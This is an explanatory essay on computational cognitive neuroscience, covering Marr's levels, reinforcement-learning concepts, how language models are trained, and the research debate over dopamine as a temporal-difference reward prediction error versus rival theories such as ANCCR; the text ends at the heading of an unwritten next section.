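# Computational cognitive neuroscience and the building of artificial minds: what models of reward, learning and decision contribute, and what they mean for safety

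## What does computational cognitive neuroscience study, and how could it help to build a mind?

Computational cognitive neuroscience tries to explain how brains perceive, learn and choose. Its researchers specify the computations that might underlie these abilities in enough detail to run on a computer, then compare the results with behaviour and recordings of brain activity. *Mind the Noise When Identifying Computational Models of Cognition from Brain Activity*, a paper on the field's methods, describes it as an emerging part of computational neuroscience that uses all the methods of imaging a working brain, such as fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen, and MEG and EEG, which measure the brain's magnetic and electrical activity from outside the skull.

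A thirsty animal hears a tone, and a second later it gets a drop of juice. At first it ignores the tone, but after enough pairings it starts to lick when the tone sounds, before the juice arrives, much as Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a bell. Computational cognitive neuroscientists try to work out which algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, would produce that learning.

Perhaps the animal stores a single number for the tone, its expectation of juice, and after every trial moves that number a fixed fraction of the way towards what actually arrived. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule of this kind in 1972, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on reinforcement learning, credits their model with capturing many, though not all, of the known facts of conditioning. Or perhaps the animal remembers every past trial and takes the average. Either way it ends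 up expecting juice at the tone, but the two procedures come apart when the juice stops. Count a drop as 1, let the fraction be one fifth, and give the animal ten trials with juice followed by ten without. The single-number procedure finishes with an expectation of about 0.10 and the averaging procedure with 0.5. So if licking tracks expectation, an animal that averages should still be licking at half strength when the other has nearly stopped, and a scientist can simply run the experiment and look. (Real animals are messier. They often start licking again after a rest, which neither procedure predicts.)

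Behaviour alone rarely settles such a question, because many procedures could produce the same licking. Researchers therefore look inside the brain for the quantities that a procedure needs. For example, *A whole-task brain model of associative recognition that accounts for human behavior* models a memory task with simulated spiking neurons and compares the model with people's performance, MEG recordings and a known fMRI effect. The paper concludes only that the combined fit makes the model a plausible hypothesis. That seems right, because a good fit to three kinds of data rules out many rival models but not all of them.

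### Marr's three levels

The usual way to organise an inquiry like this comes from David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) proposed four "nearly independent" levels of description for the nervous system. His book *Vision* (1982) has three, which became the standard set.

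The computational level is the problem that a system solves. The name misleads newcomers because this level is about goals, not computing. Marr's question for it, quoted in Boza's *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, begins "What is the goal of the computation, why is it appropriate". For the thirsty animal, the goal is to predict juice early enough to be ready for it, which is appropriate because a ready animal misses less juice. The algorithmic level is how the system reaches the goal, meaning what it stores (one number per cue, or a list of trials) and what procedure it applies to the store. The implementational level is the physical mechanism, which here means which cells hold the expectation and what changes at their connections when the expectation is wrong. The leading theory gives a large role to neurons that release dopamine, though researchers dispute how much the theory explains.

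Many algorithms can solve the same problem, and many physical mechanisms can run the same algorithm. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on levels of analysis gives the example of choosing the option with the highest expected payoff. A system could calculate and compare every expected payoff, pick the option with the highest payoff in the most likely outcome, or imagine a few outcomes and average their payoffs. Any of these procedures could run in neurons or in silicon. Multiple realizability is the main reason to think that a machine could run the brain's algorithms without having neurons. But it also means that a machine can behave like an animal in every test so far while using a quite different procedure, in which case nothing guarantees that it will behave like the animal in the next test.

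Scholars disagree about how separate the levels are. Some philosophers of science, known as mechanists, reject independent layers and want a single integrated account of the mechanism, with levels as simplified views of it. *Computational Psychiatry* adds a practical reason to doubt that the levels are independent. Some calculations that are easy to write down would be very laborious for neurons, so the brain's algorithms have to approximate them. Niv and Langdon (2016), in *Reinforcement learning with Marr*, observe that many people regard reinforcement learning as the "poster child" for Marr's scheme, with a clear problem, ready algorithms and brain signals that look strikingly like the quantities in those algorithms. They then go through the questions still open at each level, and end by calling for researchers to take inspiration across levels rather than concentrate on how each level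 constrains the others.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. For example, suppose the animal now gets the juice only if it presses a lever while the tone sounds.

A *state* is everything about the learner's situation that bears on the problem, such as whether a tone is on or off. An *action* is something the learner can do in that state, such as pressing or not pressing. The *reward* is a number that scores what happens, and the *reward function* is the rule that assigns it, such as 1 for a drop of juice and 0 for anything else. A designer or evolution fixes this rule. A *policy* is the learner's way of choosing actions. Theorists write it as a probability for each action in each state, such as a 90% chance of pressing when the tone is on and a 0% chance when it is off.

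These definitions assume that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Jensen (2023) spells out this Markov assumption in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*. If the apparatus gave a reward only on every second tone, "tone on" would not be enough to describe the state, which would also have to include whether the previous tone was rewarded.

Rewards arrive at different times, so the learner needs a way to add them up. The standard way multiplies each reward by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The total is the discounted return:

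$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Suppose the animal presses the lever and gets nothing immediately, one drop a step later, and two drops the step after that. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.52, although the animal drinks 3 drops. With γ = 0.5, the return falls to 0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1. *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration* applied the same arithmetic to a task where mice earned water. It set γ to 0.99 per hundredth of a second, so a reward worth 1 on arrival was worth about 0.37 one second earlier.

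Jensen gives three interpretations of the discount factor γ. It may describe a preference, with the learner caring more about juice now than juice later. It may describe a risk, with γ = 0.9 standing for a one-in-ten chance at each step that the episode ends before the juice comes. Or it may only be a convenience that makes learning less noisy. Jensen thinks this last interpretation fits best with how researchers generally test artificial learners after training, which is without discounting. Only the first interpretation concerns what the learner wants, so a fitted γ does not by itself show that an animal is impatient.

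*Value* is the learner's own estimate of the return still to come from a state or a plan. The juice brings reward, and the tone acquires value because juice tends to follow it. A learner acts on its values, which can be wrong. If the experimenter empties the juice bottle overnight, the reward on the next trial is 0, but the value of the tone stays high until the animal learns that juice no longer follows it.

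When modeling a laboratory animal, the experimenter sets the reward for juice to 1, which is a bad assumption once the animal has drunk its fill. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that studies of reinforcement learning typically take the reward function for granted, in both animals and machines. It lists innate reinforcers such as water, sugar, pain and some social signals, learned ones such as money, and more abstract ones such as gaining information. Nobody has a full list of what is rewarding to a brain, or a formula for calculating the reward.

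### The parts of the brain that matter here

Any short account of what a brain region does is oversimplified, but a few such accounts are useful. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, slowly learns general patterns from many experiences, and its frontal part does much of the long-term planning. The hippocampus, inside the temporal lobe, by contrast stores a single episode after one or a few exposures. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) uses this contrast as a central example. It is a research roadmap from a US National Science Foundation workshop on NeuroAI, the field in which neuroscience and AI inform each other. The striatum, deep beneath the cortex, appears to hold values or policies and to help select among competing actions. Midbrain dopamine neurons send it a signal that resembles a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received or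 newly expected and the reward previously predicted.

Two older structures deal more directly with the body. The hypothalamus monitors things like the saltiness of the blood, temperature and energy stores, and produces thirst and hunger. Without it, juice would not be especially rewarding. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord, and the midbrain is, strictly speaking, its top part. It controls breathing and fast reflexes, and also contains cells that signal arousal and novelty. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, groups the hypothalamus and brainstem as a "steering subsystem" that supplies innate drives to the parts of the brain that learn.

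### Four degrees of borrowing

*Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* argues that a model that explains how the brain performs some feat of intelligence has to perform the feat itself, so it is by definition an AI system. That is correct, but this route would lead to a mind only once the explanation was complete, and most models so far explain one feat at a time. Meanwhile, engineers borrow individual pieces, and how much they need to know about the brain depends on which pieces they copy.

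The loosest kind of borrowing takes only a general principle from neuroscience. Zador and colleagues trace the attention mechanism in today's language models to the idea that the cortex gives its limited processing to the inputs that matter. To use such a principle, an engineer needs to know that brains do something similar and that it helps them, but not how they do it. Because the connection to the brain is so weak, the machine's success is little evidence of how the brain works. Zador and colleagues complain that engineers often draw on neuroscience "at the level of loose metaphor".

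Borrowing an algorithm requires more. The engineer needs to know which quantities the brain keeps track of, what rule updates them, and what evidence favours that rule over its rivals. The tone experiment supplies evidence of this kind. It hardly matters which cells carry out the computation. Some of the available algorithms are still conjectures about the brain. According to predictive coding, for example, each level of the cortex predicts its input and passes upwards only what it failed to predict. Zador and colleagues call the idea influential but say that the direct physiological evidence is still contested. A machine built on it might work very well, but its success would not show that the cortex uses the same method.

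An engineer can also borrow the brain's architecture, meaning its division into parts and the signals that run between them. This requires knowing what each part learns and from which signal. *Integrating unsupervised and reinforcement learning in human categorical perception* describes a model built this way. It has three parts: a perceptual part, an action part that is modelled on the striatum's wider circuit and the motor cortex and learns from reward, and a motivational part that produces the reward. These parts are arranged roughly as in a brain, but the modellers supplied the motive. The motivational part receives a signal from the environment indicating whether the action was correct, and the modellers had already decided what counted as a good outcome.

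The most direct way to borrow from the brain is to copy its measured wiring. Anatomists have now mapped the whole brain of a fruit fly at the level of single connections, roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Copying in enough detail would lead to whole brain emulation, a simulation that reproduces the behaviour of a particular brain from its measured structure. Much of the attraction is that, in principle, this requires no theory of how the brain thinks. But Zador and colleagues call anatomy "necessary but not sufficient", because reproducing behaviour also requires physiology (how the cells respond and how strongly they affect one another), a model of the body and a world for the body to act in. They still think a coarse copy of a mouse brain, with some 70 million neurons, is feasible within five years. They put a working copy of the human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons,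 some 600,000 times as many as the fly's, about twenty years away. These are hopes from people arguing for the research, who themselves note that five-year projections in fast-moving fields tend to be optimistic.

### How a large language model is trained

Any machine built on the brain's principles will be compared with large language models, whose training looks rather different from the animal's. Engineers start with a network whose connection strengths, or weights, are random numbers. They feed it text in pieces about the size of a short word. At each point the network gives a probability to every possible next piece, and an automatic procedure then adjusts all the weights to make the piece that actually came next a little more probable. Pretraining repeats this trillions of times and produces a network that can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer a question. Developers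 therefore train it further on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which people say which of two answers they prefer, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its prediction serves as the reward. Many developers have since added reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. After that the weights usually stay fixed. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a companion report from the same workshop, describes a language model as having only two time scales, a long and expensive pretraining and a fast period of use that leaves the weights alone. The thirsty animal's brain, by contrast, changes a little with every tone. A language model can pick things up within a conversation, since the earlier text remains part of its input, but nothing carries over to the next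 conversation unless someone stores that text or trains the model again.

Language models already use reinforcement learning, with reward functions that people chose, and nobody has copied a brain in much detail to build them. This sharpens two questions about computational cognitive neuroscience, whether it helps to build minds and whether it makes artificial minds safer or more dangerous. To show that it helps, one would want cases in which a finding about the brain came first and made a machine better, since a resemblance noticed afterwards is much weaker evidence. As for safety, the scientist in the tone experiment controls the juice, and an animal that learns something odd does little harm. A machine that kept learning throughout its life, as an animal does, would also need a reward function. Someone would have to write that function without knowing the brain's own, and the machine would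 then act on whatever values it had learned.

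## How does the brain learn from reward, and how secure is the theory?

The leading theory of how brains learn from reward holds that dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error, which the brain uses to correct its estimates of value, much as a temporal-difference learning program does. The theory has more evidence behind it than most claims about which algorithm a brain runs. Researchers have criticized it heavily since 2022, however, and some of their criticisms are valid.

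### From Rescorla and Wagner to temporal differences

In its full form, the Rescorla-Wagner rule covers several cues at once. Write V for the value of one cue, R for the reward on this trial, and α for the *learning rate*, the fraction by which each trial moves the value:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(R - V_{\text{total}})$$

V_total is the sum of the values of every cue present, and the term in brackets is the error. Suppose a tone already has a value of 1 because juice always follows it, and the experimenter starts switching on a light together with the tone. The total is already 1, so the juice produces no error and the light gains no value. Real animals likewise barely respond to the light alone after such training, although juice has followed it many times. Psychologists call this blocking, and it is a large part of why they think learning depends on surprise, not just pairing.

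The rule treats a whole trial as one lump, so it has nothing to say about when things happen within a trial. Nor can it explain how a cue gains value by predicting another cue. Temporal-difference (TD) learning deals with both problems by making a prediction at every moment and comparing each prediction with the next one. Starkweather and Uchida (2021), in *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors*, give the error and the update as

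$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

Here s is the state, r the reward and γ the discount factor. V(s_t) is what the learner expected a moment ago. The other terms add the reward it just received to the discounted value of the state it has reached, which gives a better-grounded expectation.

In a simple example, a reward of 1 follows a cue, the learning rate is 0.5 and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The learner can't predict when the cue will come, so it expects no reward before the cue appears. On the fourth trial, the experimenter withholds the reward.

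| Trial | Error when the cue appears | Error when the reward is due | Value of the cue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, reward | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2, reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3, reward | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4, no reward | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

On each rewarded trial, the error at the reward halves and the error at the cue grows, so the surprise shifts from the juice to the earliest cue that predicts it. When the reward is missing on trial four, the error is large and negative, and the cue loses half its value.

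Now suppose the experimenter had left the cue's value at 0.875 and started to flash a light one step before the cue. On the first such trial the light has no value, so the cue's arrival produces an error of 0.875, and the light's value rises to 0.4375 before the learner has tasted any juice on that trial. Over many repetitions, value spreads backwards along a chain of events in this way, and in the simplest version the learner never has to remember more than one step.

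### What dopamine neurons do

Wolfram Schultz had spent years recording from single dopamine neurons in monkeys when, in 1997, he and the theorists Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out how closely the recordings resembled the errors of a TD learner. An unexpected drop of juice made the neurons fire a burst. Once a monkey had learned that a cue predicted juice, the burst came at the cue and the juice itself produced little or no response. If the juice then failed to arrive, firing dropped below its usual rate at about the moment when the juice was due. That last finding is the hardest to explain in any other way, because nothing happens in the outside world at that moment. The pause has to come from an expectation, and one that includes the time of delivery. (The match was never exact. Dopamine neurons fire only a few times a second at rest, so they have much less room to fall than to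 rise.)

The size of the dopamine response also depends on what the animal expected. In *Dopamine transients encode reward prediction errors independent of learning rates*, Mah, Golden and Constantinople (2024) measured dopamine release in 14 rats while tones signalled how much water was on offer. An offer of 20 microlitres triggered more dopamine release during a run of small offers than during a run of large ones.

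None of this shows that dopamine causes the learning. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether it does. They first taught rats that one cue predicted a reward. They then presented a new cue alongside the old one, with the same reward, and activated the rats' dopamine neurons as the reward arrived. They did this with optogenetics, in which researchers give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein and then switch them on or off with light from an optical fibre. The old cue already fully predicted the reward, so there should have been no prediction error and the rats should have learned nothing about the new cue, an effect called blocking. But the rats later responded to the new cue when it appeared alone, as though the reward had surprised them.

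Starkweather and Uchida also describe an experiment by Chang and colleagues that worked in the opposite direction. Rats learned that each of two cues predicted three food pellets. They then got both cues together and six pellets, exactly what they should have expected, but the experimenters silenced dopamine neurons while the rats ate the last three. Afterwards the rats responded less to one of the cues, as if those pellets had never come. (The experimenters had kept reminding the rats of the other cue's worth.)

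Extra dopamine would also strengthen learning if dopamine signalled value itself rather than prediction error. Maes and colleagues tested this possibility by using light to silence dopamine neurons at the start of a cue that already predicted reward. If dopamine carried the cue's value, silencing it should have removed the expectation of reward and allowed the animals to learn about a second cue that came between the first and the reward. They did not learn about it, which favours an error signal. Starkweather and Uchida call the design compelling but note that nobody recorded dopamine during the silencing, and that the value could have rebounded as soon as the light went off.

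### A circuit that subtracts

For a long time nobody knew how neurons could subtract one moment's value from the next. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, traces the subtraction to a loop between dopamine neurons and the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum.

They began by replacing the reward with dopamine itself. Five mice smelled an odour, and on 75% of those trials a laser then stimulated the dopamine fibres in the accumbens, matched in strength to the effect of an 8-microlitre drop of water. Over days of training, dopamine neurons began to respond to the odour and responded less to stimulation that the mice expected, and their activity dipped when the stimulation failed to come. These are the signs of a TD error, but the odour response and the dip were only about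 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. The researchers suspect that their stimulation was too weak and local, or that a natural reward contributes something else. One type of accumbens cell, the D1 neuron (named after the dopamine receptor it carries), responded more and more strongly to the odour over training. It did not respond to the dopamine itself, so its activity looked like a value.

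The team then drove the D1 neurons of untrained mice in seven patterns, including steady trains of pulses and ramps up and down, and measured how the dopamine neurons responded. Dopamine responded mostly to changes in D1 activity rather than to its level. A steady train produced a burst when it began and a dip when it stopped. A slow ramp up had little effect until it ended abruptly, which produced a large dip. The circuit behaves as if it subtracts slightly older input from the latest input, which is close to γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

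One detail fits the TD formula better than it fits plain subtraction. During a long steady train, dopamine settled a little below its baseline. In the formula, a constant value of 1 with γ = 0.9 gives an error of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 at every step, because the expected reward never gets closer. Campbell and colleagues estimated γ in these neurons from the balance of excitation and inhibition, and got 0.53 per second. Earlier estimates from behaving mice were 0.56 and about 0.9. At 0.53, a reward ten seconds away would be worth less than 0.002 of an immediate one, so neurons like these could not by themselves explain why mice work for distant rewards. They suggest that a population of neurons with different discount factors could cover longer delays.

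They also tested the circuit with real water by injecting a drug that silences the accumbens. The drug did not change the dopamine response to unexpected water, but it greatly increased the response to water that an odour had predicted, as if the expectation were missing.

Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, collected outside reactions for the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. Nathaniel Daw, a theorist at Princeton, thought the work supported the prediction-error model. Kauê Costa of the University of Alabama at Birmingham wanted to see stimulation of the circuit change an animal's choices, since the evidence of learning in the artificial task came from facial movements. He also pointed out that the mice were awake, so other brain regions could have been involved. The experiments show that this circuit can compute something very like a TD error,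 even before any training, but they don't show how much everyday learning depends on it.

### Many predictions in place of one

In the simplest version of the theory, all dopamine neurons signal the same error in predicting the average reward. Will Dabney and colleagues at DeepMind and Harvard argued in 2020 that different neurons instead learn different predictions, some optimistic and some pessimistic, which together describe the whole range of likely rewards.

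The trick is to let a cell weigh good and bad surprises differently. Suppose that a reward is 0 or 1 with equal odds, and that a cell learns from positive errors at a rate of 0.3 and from negative errors at 0.1. Its prediction V stops drifting when the average push upwards equals the average push downwards:

$$0.5 \times 0.3 \times (1 - V) = 0.5 \times 0.1 \times V$$

This gives V = 0.75. A cell with the two rates swapped settles at 0.25, and a cell with equal rates settles at the true average of 0.5. If the reward were a guaranteed 0.5, all three cells would settle at 0.5. The average reward is the same in both cases, but the spread of predictions distinguishes the gamble from the sure thing.

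Dabney and colleagues tested the idea on recordings from mice that received water drops of seven sizes at random. For each neuron they looked for the reversal point, the drop size at which its response changed from a dip to a burst. If all the neurons shared one prediction, they should all have reversed at the same size, apart from noise. Instead, a middling drop produced a burst in some neurons, as if it were better than predicted, and a dip in others, as if it were worse. Neurons can differ for many reasons unrelated to the theory, so a second test matters more. The neurons with high reversal points also tended to respond more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones, as the theory requires.

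Researchers later looked for the same code in the striatum, where the predictions should be. *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* reports a mouse experiment that varied the average reward and its variance independently, and found striatal activity that tracked the variance. Neurons with D1 dopamine receptors mainly encoded the high end of the range of rewards, and those with D2 receptors the low end. Destroying the dopamine input disrupted this code but left the coding of average reward intact, which is hard to reconcile with the view that dopamine errors alone keep the average up to date.

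### Learning backwards from the reward

Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed a different theory in 2022, called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations). The theory holds that when something important happens, the brain learns by looking back for its likely cause. Vijay Namboodiri, whose laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, developed the theory, gives an example in The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*. Someone who falls ill after eating at a new restaurant looks back, decides the restaurant was the likely cause, and avoids it from then on.

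A TD learner asks how much reward is still to come. An ANCCR learner asks how often a cue came before the reward, p(c|r), and compares that with how often the cue comes anyway. It then converts the answer into a forecast with Bayes' rule:

$$p(r|c) = p(c|r)\,\frac{p(r)}{p(c)}$$

If a tone sounds 20 times an hour, juice comes 10 times, and a tone precedes every drop, then the probability that a tone came before a given drop, p(c|r), is 1, and the predicted chance of juice after each tone is 1 × 10/20, or 50%. In this theory, dopamine marks the events that should prompt the brain to look back at what preceded them. The theory also predicts that, in common experiments, the dopamine signal rises at cues and shrinks at predicted rewards, so the classic recordings do not distinguish between the two theories.

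Uchida answered in The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* with two findings that he thinks ANCCR cannot explain naturally. In one experiment, his group let mice approach a reward in virtual reality, then teleported them forwards or backwards. Dopamine rose briefly after a forward teleport and fell briefly after a backward one, as expected if it signals changes in value. Jeong's team say that their model reproduces this result, but Uchida examined their code's output and disagreed. His other example is that dopamine dips further after a missing reward when the reward was 90% likely than when it was 10% likely. He says that ANCCR needs extra, untested assumptions to produce this.

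### What the animal believes about its situation

Much of the dispute is about what counts as a state. The TD formula requires the learner's current state as an input, but an animal often cannot tell which state it is in. In a belief-state model, the animal gives each possible state a probability and averages the states' values, weighted by those probabilities.

Starkweather and Uchida describe an experiment that shows the difference. Water arrived between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds after a cue, on every trial in one version and on 90% of trials in the other. If the arrival times are spread evenly, an animal in the 90% version that is still waiting at 2.0 seconds, the halfway point, should estimate the chance that water is coming at 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. By 2.6 seconds the chance falls to about 53%. A late drop is therefore more surprising than an early one, but only in the version where water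 sometimes fails to come. Dopamine neurons followed this pattern, responding most to the latest drops only in the 90% version. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (Qü, Tai and colleagues, 2025) also links dopamine to inference, in animals that had to act for their reward.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues used belief states to answer ANCCR in 2025. Mice learned that an odour predicted water and then began to get extra water at other times. The extra water came without warning for some mice and after a different odour for others. Either way, the original odour became a less distinctive sign of water, so a learner that tracks how far reward depends on that odour should have valued it less in both groups. But licking and dopamine responses to the odour fell only when the extra water came without warning. A TD model can explain this if it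 represents the gaps between trials suitably. Unannounced water makes the gap valuable, so the odour causes a smaller prediction error. For example, an odour worth 0.8 produces an error of only 0.5 if the animal was already expecting 0.3. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary published with the study, took the result as reaffirming the TD account against its recent challengers.

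*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues that this conclusion is premature. If two odours both lead to water, mice may group them and learn that some odour always precedes water. That broader association still holds when the extra water has its own odour, and it could protect the original association. It would fail only if water arrived without an odour. The objection is reasonable, and Qian and colleagues' result does not exclude it. Pairing each odour with a different kind of reward might discourage the grouping and distinguish the two explanations.

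### How the spacing of rewards sets the speed of learning

The recent evidence that most challenges the standard theory comes from Namboodiri's laboratory. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught thirty mice that a quarter-second tone predicted sugar water, with a different gap between trials for each group. In an ordinary TD model, the modeller picks a constant learning rate, so mice that get ten times as many pairings an hour should learn in far less time. The last column below multiplies the gap by the number of trials.

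| Gap between trials | Average trials before the mice learned | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

With gaps of 30 seconds to 10 minutes between trials, the number of pairings made no measurable difference to how long the mice took to learn, even when nine out of ten pairings were removed. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after about 36 trials with one-minute gaps and 3.6 trials with ten-minute gaps. The rule failed at one-hour gaps, where it predicted learning within 1.3 trials.

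ANCCR gives a reason for the pattern. The learner updates p(c|r) only when a reward arrives, but it updates the ratio p(r)/p(c) continuously. Bayes' rule combines the two correctly only if both cover the same stretch of the past, so if rewards become ten times rarer, each one has to move p(c|r) ten times as far.

The researchers ruled out several other explanations. Mice that got only six trials a day at one-minute gaps still learned slowly, so having few trials a day did not explain the faster learning with ten-minute gaps. Leaving such mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes did not speed up their learning, and playing irrelevant tones during the ten-minute gaps did not slow learning. The team then kept the one-minute gaps but left out half the rewards, which doubled the time between rewards without changing the time between tones. These mice needed 45 rewards to learn, about half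 as many as when every tone was rewarded. How much mice learn from a reward therefore depends on the time since the last one. That result is also a problem for a rival account from Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, in which learning depends on how much information a cue gives about when the reward will come. According to Burke and colleagues, theories of this kind predict no change in the number of rewards needed, though a version that learns only at rewards might be consistent with the result.

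In the worked example above, a missing reward produces a negative error as soon as the cue gains value. In the mice that got half their rewards, dopamine began to respond to the tone after about 25 omitted rewards, but it began to dip at the omissions only after about 107. Burke and colleagues concede that a TD model could allow for this if the animal learns that the reward is coming before it learns when.

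In the spacing study, the best ordinary TD model fitted the behaviour far worse than ANCCR did. When the researchers let the TD learning rate grow with the time between rewards, the model came much closer, but by their statistical measure it was still only about one-sixteenth as well supported as ANCCR. It also still learned too slowly when rewards were far apart. The researchers fairly call the adjustment ad hoc, since a TD learner updates at every moment and there is no evident reason for its learning rate to depend on when the last reward came. But the work of Mah and colleagues suggests that dopamine may not set the learning rate. Their rats learned faster just after the run of offers changed, yet dopamine release tracked the prediction error in the same way whether the rats were learning fast or slowly. If some other process in the brain, not yet identified, sets the learning rate, the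 spacing rule may mostly reflect that process.

### Why dopamine sometimes ramps up

In some tasks dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it knows well. In a fully trained TD learner, the prediction error should stay at zero during the approach. Suppose an animal passes through places A, B and C and then gets juice worth 1, with γ = 0.9. After enough training the values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. They rise towards the juice, but the error on moving from A to B is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and the later errors are also 0. Namboodiri argues that any error late in the approach would raise the earlier values on the next run and so cancel itself, and that a stable ramp therefore cannot be a TD error in the original sense.

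The idea that dopamine signals value after all fits badly with the teleport experiment. A dual-process account from 2026 keeps the prediction error and adds a second source of value. On this view, the brain can quickly work out what a place is worth from a model of the world, while its stored values catch up slowly. The estimate of future reward blends both sources, but the prediction being corrected is the stored value alone, because the error serves to improve that value. Until the stored values catch up, a gap remains between this estimate and the prediction, and it widens near the reward.

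In simulations, this arrangement produces ramps, and the stored values become accurate sooner than with ordinary TD learning. It also fits two observations. In mice that ran back and forth along a track for water, the ramps faded over long training and returned when the rewards changed. In rats in a maze, a single missed reward shrank the ramp on the next visit, even when the rat came by another route. The key prediction, which still needs to be tested, is that cutting off the input from the frontal cortex to the dopamine neurons should abolish the ramps.

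In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, mice ran down a virtual corridor for sugar water, with either short or long gaps between runs. They ran equally fast near the reward in both conditions, yet dopamine ramped only when the gaps were short. This complicates the dual-process account, whose equations contain nothing that depends on the gap. ANCCR, which ties learning to the time between rewards, explains this result more easily.

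### Errors about things other than reward

The rear end of the striatum, called the tail, also receives dopamine, but the signal there seems to have a different function. Greenstreet and colleagues reported in 2025 that it carries an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly it was predicted to take that action in that situation. Their mice learned to go left or right depending on a sound. If a mouse already goes left 60% of the time at a certain sound, going left produces an error of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which makes it more likely to go left next time. The calculation doesn't include reward, so the signal strengthens whatever the animal keeps doing. The researchers found that action prediction errors cannot produce sensible behaviour by themselves. Reward prediction errors first steer the animal towards the right action, and action prediction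 errors then make that choice stable, which is a plausible way for habits to form.

Even the more familiar dopamine neurons respond to changes that a single number for value cannot capture. In 2017 Takahashi and colleagues found that rats' dopamine neurons fired when one flavour of milk unexpectedly replaced another that the rats liked equally well. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information* (2025) discusses the wider problem that dopamine errors appear to help animals learn which events go together, as well as how good they are. One possible answer is that dopamine neurons signal errors in many kinds of prediction, of which reward prediction is the most studied.

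### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, has argued since the late 1980s that dopamine has less to do with pleasure or learning than people assume. He distinguishes *liking*, the pleasure of receiving a reward, from *wanting*, the motivation to pursue a reward, which the reward or its cues can trigger. The two usually occur together in everyday life, but experiments can separate them.

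Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes, as human babies do, and Berridge uses these reactions to measure liking. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine will starve beside a full bowl of food, yet they lick their lips normally when an experimenter puts sugar in their mouths. Mice with unusually high dopamine work harder for a sweet reward without seeming to enjoy it more. Liking appears to depend more on small regions that respond to the brain's own opioids. In *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval*, Halbout, Marshall and colleagues (2019) found that rats relied on dopamine pathways to go after a reward when a cue prompted them, but not to collect it. Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson propose that addictive drugs make the wanting system ever more sensitive to drug cues, so craving can grow while pleasure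 fades.

The TD formulas have no separate term for liking. The term r is the reward the learning system receives, and it need not match what the animal enjoys. Wanting looks more like value, except that changing dopamine can change wanting before the animal has had any chance to learn. That makes many stimulation experiments hard to interpret, since an animal that responds more under stimulation may have learned something or may just be more eager. Steinberg's experiment is less ambiguous than most, because the rats responded to the new cue later, without stimulation.

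### What survives

In ordinary conditioning, dopamine behaves like an error signal, and changing it at the moment of reward changes what an animal learns. The basic recordings and causal experiments behind these findings are secure enough that every rival theory has to account for them, and even Namboodiri grants that considerable data fit the prediction-error account. The subtraction circuit strongly supports that account, but the evidence for it comes from one laboratory's preprint. Much of the argument is between Uchida's group and Namboodiri's, so it would help if researchers with no stake in either theory repeated the central experiments.

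The spacing results are strong evidence against a learning rate that stays the same for every trial, and weaker evidence against the error signal itself. Ramps are evidence against the idea that dopamine signals only the errors of stored values. The distributional code and the action errors are better seen as extensions of the theory, since both keep learning from prediction errors but drop the single message broadcast to the whole brain. Berridge's findings rule out dopamine as a pleasure signal, which TD learning never required, and they add an immediate effect on motivation that is missing from the formulas.

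Belief states help TD learning explain several awkward results, but a modeller who can choose the states freely can fit almost anything. Namboodiri says colleagues have told him that no experiment could falsify TD learning. Uchida agrees that it is a broad class of models and wants experiments to test what those models all share, such as sensitivity to changes in value. The teleport experiment was such a test, and TD learning passed it. Neither ANCCR nor any version of TD learning yet explains everything from the spacing rule to the ramps.

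## How does the brain plan and decide?

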